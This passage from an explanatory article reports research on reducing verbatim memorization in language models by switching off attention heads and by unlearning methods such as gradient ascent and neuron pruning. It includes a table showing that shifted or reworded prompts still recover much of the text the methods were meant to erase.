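In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off some of a model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They searched for heads that a model could lose without getting worse at predicting text from a standard benchmark. In GPT-2 XL, they switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads. The model had previously continued 5,540 passages exactly for 32 tokens, and it still reproduced 473 of them afterward. Its predictions on the benchmark improved slightly.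 In Pythia 6.9B, the number of reproduced passages fell from 20,000 to 3,500.

Switching off the same number of heads at random reduced copying by a similar amount, but GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 10 to 147. A model that can hardly predict text will not reproduce it either, so a drop in copying is only useful evidence if the model still works. The evidence that it still works after the chosen heads are switched off is limited, because the researchers chose the heads and measured the loss in performance on the same benchmark, though with different passages. They did not test factual recall. They also used only greedy decoding, which can miss memorized passages.

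Neither method removes stored text, because the parameters stay the same and anyone who has them can run the model without the steering or with all its heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro say that their method does not guarantee privacy and should not count as unlearning.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove particular texts from a finished model by changing its parameters. Huang and colleagues tested three methods on a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters. Gradient ascent trains the model in reverse to make the memorized text less likely. Sparse fine-tuning is similar but changes only a small share of the parameters, and neuron pruning switches off individual units. Each method aimed to stop the model from continuing a 50-token prompt from each text with the 50 tokens it had memorized.

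They then made about a thousand variants of each text's prompt by starting or ending it at a slightly different point, or by replacing a word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens the model still reproduced with the most successful variant of each kind.

| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
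| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of texts that the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Some of the increase comes from giving the model a thousand attempts instead of one, but it could not have reproduced 50 tokens so often if unlearning had erased them. These methods mainly stopped one particular prompt from producing its continuation.

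Neuron pruning held up better, but the pruned model often answered the altered prompts with repetitive text. Huang and colleagues attribute these difficulties to models filling in parts of a memorized passage from their general knowledge of language, which leaves no separate stored copy to delete. The ordinary English and Python on the weather-station page would be hard to unlearn for the same reason, and erasing the function names would remove the part that the station's owner needs.
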